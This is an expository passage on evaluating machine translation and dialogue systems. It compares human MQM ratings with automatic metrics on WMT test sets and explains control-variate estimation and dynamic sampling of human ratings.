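The strongest evidence against relying on human raters comes from comparing them directly with metrics. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) used seven WMT test sets from 2020 to 2024 in which several groups of people had rated the same translations. For each test set, Proietti and colleagues used one set of MQM ratings as the standard and scored the other human ratings as if they were metrics.

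Proietti and colleagues kept only segments for which they could divide the raters into separate groups, because the agreement between two sets of ratings would have been too high if the same person had contributed to both. This left 145 to 1,065 segments per test set, translated by 9 to 15 systems.

The table shows some of the results as percentages, using soft pairwise accuracy for systems and tie-calibrated accuracy for single translations.

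| Test set | Evaluator | Systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2020 | people, MQM | 96.5 | 58.9 |
| | BLEURT-20 | 85.5 | 51.7 |
| English–German, 2022 | people, MQM | 94.5 | 55.6 |
| | MetricX-23, without reference | 94.9 | 57.6 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | people, MQM | 95.2 | 52.9 |
| | xCOMET ensemble | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| | people, a form of DA | 86.3 | 39.4 |
| English–Spanish, 2024 | people, ESA | 80.1 | 63.8 |
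| | CometKiwi-XXL | 86.1 | 67.2 |

The additional MQM ratings were consistently at the top only in the 2020 data. On later data, metrics often matched or beat human ratings, especially on single translations. Non-MQM human ratings usually did worse than the best metrics. The overall pattern held when Proietti and colleagues used other human ratings as the standard.

They still consider it too early to claim that metrics have reached parity with human evaluators. Tie-calibrated accuracy may favour metrics because it rewards finely graded scores, while people give coarser ones. Some of the human ratings may also have been poor. On the 2023 English–German data, most sets of human ratings were in the same significance group as BLEU for ranking systems, though that test set had only 145 segments.

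The translations may also have been too easy to judge. A sentinel metric that is given only the translation ranked systems as well as a set of ESA ratings did, and it did better than those ratings on individual translations. This metric cannot check whether the meaning is right, so most of the translations probably differed only in fluency. Human raters might again outperform the metrics on harder texts, where systems make more errors of meaning.

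A metric can also score highly because it has learned the habits of particular raters. Proietti and colleagues mention a 2024 metric by Mara Finkelstein and colleagues that reached exceptionally high agreement because its developers had optimised it to match the same raters whose judgements served as the standard. Such a metric might not agree as well with other competent raters.

### Matching a rater is not replacing the standard

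Suppose two raters' scores for single translations correlate at 0.5, and a metric correlates at 0.75 with the average score of infinitely many such raters. By the noise ceiling formula, the metric's correlation with one rater is $0.75 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.53, so the metric correlates with each rater slightly more strongly than the two raters correlate with each other.

However, averaging raters' scores reduces their random error. The average of two raters would correlate with the long-run average at 0.82, and the average of ten at 0.95. Running the metric again gives the same scores, so its correlation stays at 0.75, which is higher than one rater's but lower than that of two raters averaged.

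A metric would have to remain accurate on new systems and texts to replace human ratings as the standard, and someone would have to verify that it did. Proietti and colleagues needed at least two sets of human ratings for every test set to investigate this. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* also concludes that better evaluation depends on careful annotation by skilled linguists.

### Correcting a small human sample with a metric

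A benchmark can use both kinds of evidence through a statistical method called control variates. Suppose a system has produced *N* outputs, and people rate *n* of them, chosen at random. Let $\bar y$ be the average human rating of the sample, $\bar g_n$ the metric's average on the same sample, and $\bar g_N$ its average on all the outputs. The estimate of the system's quality is

$$\hat\mu = \bar y + \alpha\,(\bar g_N - \bar g_n), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{Cov}(y, g)}{\text{Var}(g)}$$

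The factor *α* converts the metric's scale to the human one. Suppose people give 100 of 10,000 outputs an average of 70 points. The metric averages 0.82 on those 100 but 0.80 on all 10,000, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. If *α* is 50, the corrected estimate is $70 + 50 \times (0.80 - 0.82)$, or 69 points.

The metric's bias does not carry over into the estimate. If the metric overrates every output from this system by the same amount, both of its averages rise equally and the correction does not change. If its scores are unrelated to the ratings, *α* is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the human average. Researchers have to estimate *α* from the ratings, which adds a small error that quickly becomes negligible as the sample grows.

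If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single ratings and *ρ* their correlation with the metric's scores, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1 - \big(1 - \tfrac{n}{N}\big)\rho^2\Big)$$

When unrated outputs far outnumber rated ones, *n*/*N* is close to 0, and both the variance and the number of ratings needed for a given precision fall by a fraction equal to the squared correlation. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the ratings needed by 25%, a correlation of 0.3 reduces them by only 9%, and halving them requires a correlation of 0.71. If people have already rated every output, the metric doesn't make the estimate more precise.

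The sample has to be random. WMT's 2025 raters saw the segments whose translations differed most, and a plain average over those segments does not represent the whole test set, even with this correction.

### How much this saves in practice

Chaganty and colleagues tested the method on about 10,000 human judgments of news summaries and answers to questions. With BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and a measure of sentence similarity as the metrics, it reduced the number of human judgments needed by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method could do better in the worst case with the same metric and ratings.

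Noise in the ratings was partly responsible. Let *γ* be the variance due to disagreement between raters, divided by the variance in the outputs' true quality, and let $\rho_f$ be the metric's correlation with the average of endlessly many raters. Then

$$\text{share of ratings saved} = \frac{\rho_f^2}{1 + \gamma}$$

For grades of a summary's overall quality, *γ* was 1. Even a perfect metric would then reduce the number of ratings needed by only half, because it cannot predict a single rater's random error. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that the existing metrics they tested would have reduced the number by 30% to 41% if the ratings had been free of noise.

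Counting the edits workers made to correct a summary reduced the noise, lowering *γ* to 0.36. But this cost about $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15, which may outweigh the benefit. It also measures something different, since a summary that needs few corrections is not always a good one.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* extends the method to comparing two translation systems. It uses the difference between the two systems' scores on each segment, so the saving in annotation is the squared correlation between the human and metric differences. The tests used six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, with 20 to 200 rated segments and 800 unrated ones. MetricX narrowed the confidence intervals much more than BLEU did. Combining GEMBA with human ratings gave narrower intervals than the ratings alone. These combined intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time, compared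 with 30% for intervals from GEMBA alone.

The same paper recommends having people rate both systems on the same segments, because using different segments raised the variance by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. It also recommends a significance test based on random swaps when there are few ratings, because the standard test can then report too many false differences.

For dialogue, the share of human ratings that a metric could save varies widely with its correlation with those ratings. G-Eval's Pearson correlation of 0.575 with ratings of Topical-Chat replies would save about a third of the ratings. A correlation of 0.17, the best average for whole conversations in the 2025 challenge, would save about 3%. These figures are rough because the formula requires the correlation among one system's outputs, and the published correlations pool several systems.

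### Spending more ratings on the best systems

WMT's official ranking of translation systems comes from human ratings, but until 2025 an automatic ranking helped determine which systems people rated. WMT (2026) planned to drop both the automatic selection and the preliminary automatic ranking. The organisers would still exclude broken entries. If there were too many submissions, they might also exclude the worst systems, but only from the track with no limits on model size or openness.

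Rating that many systems equally would spend much of the budget on systems with no chance of winning. WMT therefore planned dynamic sampling, which uses the ratings collected so far to help choose which system people rate next. Zouhar and colleagues confirm that WMT used it live in 2026, and that year's findings paper is subtitled *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

In the version that Zouhar and colleagues recommend, people first rate every system on the same five segments. A program ranks the systems by their average rating so far, then picks the next one to rate at random, with probability proportional to 1/rank. With four systems, the current leader gets 48% of the new ratings and the others get 24%, 16% and 12%. Every system goes through the segments in the same order, so any two systems have many rated segments in common. The program updates the ranking as ratings arrive,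 so a system that started badly can still move up.

The 1/rank rule follows from how much each error matters. Suppose a benchmark gives system *m* an importance of $\omega_m$, and its average has a variance of $\sigma^2/n_m$ after $n_m$ ratings. With a fixed total number of ratings, the weighted sum

$$\sum_m \omega_m\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n_m}$$

is smallest when $n_m$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\omega_m}$. Zouhar and colleagues set the importance to 1/rank², so the number of ratings should be proportional to 1/rank. A benchmark that cares equally about all systems should rate them equally.

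This rule can waste ratings on a system that is already far ahead. Another version estimates how likely each pair of systems is to be ranked correctly, then picks the system whose next rating would add the most certainty.

Zouhar and colleagues simulated these methods on 37 WMT evaluations from 2023 to 2025, with about 290,000 ratings in total. They treated the ranking from all the ratings as the truth and checked how well each method recovered it from fewer ratings. The table shows Kendall correlations averaged over different budgets. The weighted version counts errors near the top of the ranking more heavily.

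| Method | Weighted towards the top | All systems equal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal number of ratings for each system | 0.924 | 0.892 |
| Probability proportional to 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.885 |
| Most added certainty | 0.950 | 0.881 |

In a simulation with equal rating budgets, sampling by rank removed about a third of the remaining error near the top of the ranking. Because the budgets were equal, the simulation did not measure what percentage of ratings this method would save. The ranking of all systems became slightly less accurate because the weak systems received fewer ratings.

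Metrics can still help order the segments for human rating. Zouhar and colleagues used MetricX scores to estimate which segments were difficult and put those first. Comparing plain averages would then be unfair to weaker systems, since people would have rated them only on the difficult segments. The program therefore estimates each system's quality and each segment's difficulty, and fills in the missing scores. With this correction, and with segments also ordered by how long they take to rate, the weighted correlation rose to 0.962.

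In live evaluation, annotators may become stricter as the program concentrates on the best systems, because they see fewer bad translations. The simulation could not test this. A fixed scale with clear descriptions might limit the shift.

### When a metric alone is enough

The case for relying on a metric alone is clearest in daily development. Developers comparing today's version of a system with yesterday's can't wait for human raters, and a wrong choice usually does little harm because later tests can correct it. The two versions share most of their design, so a metric's bias toward a certain style affects both about equally. If the difference between them is also large, the metric is probably right. In Microsoft's data, COMET scored the better system higher in 96.5% of the pairs for which people saw a significant difference.

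Metrics are also useful for discarding broken output. Kanojia and colleagues found that their three metrics agreed closely across 80,000 candidate translations, mainly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones. The metrics were much less reliable at choosing among usable translations, and they could accept a fluent translation into the wrong language as usable.

A developer who relies on a metric in this way should know that its scores agree with human ratings on similar texts and languages, and should not have used it to train the system. Even then, small errors can build up. A developer who keeps the best-scoring version every day for a year slowly tunes the system to the metric, and should have people rate the result before claiming it has improved.

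A large difference in metric scores is less reliable when the systems are of different kinds. In Egyptian Arabic, human raters scored the system that ranked first on AutoRank in 2025 more than 70 points below GPT-4.1.

A program can check whether a dialogue system booked the right flight, but it is much harder to measure automatically whether the caller found the conversation pleasant. A developer who wants to make conversations more pleasant will therefore need some human ratings, even for routine decisions.
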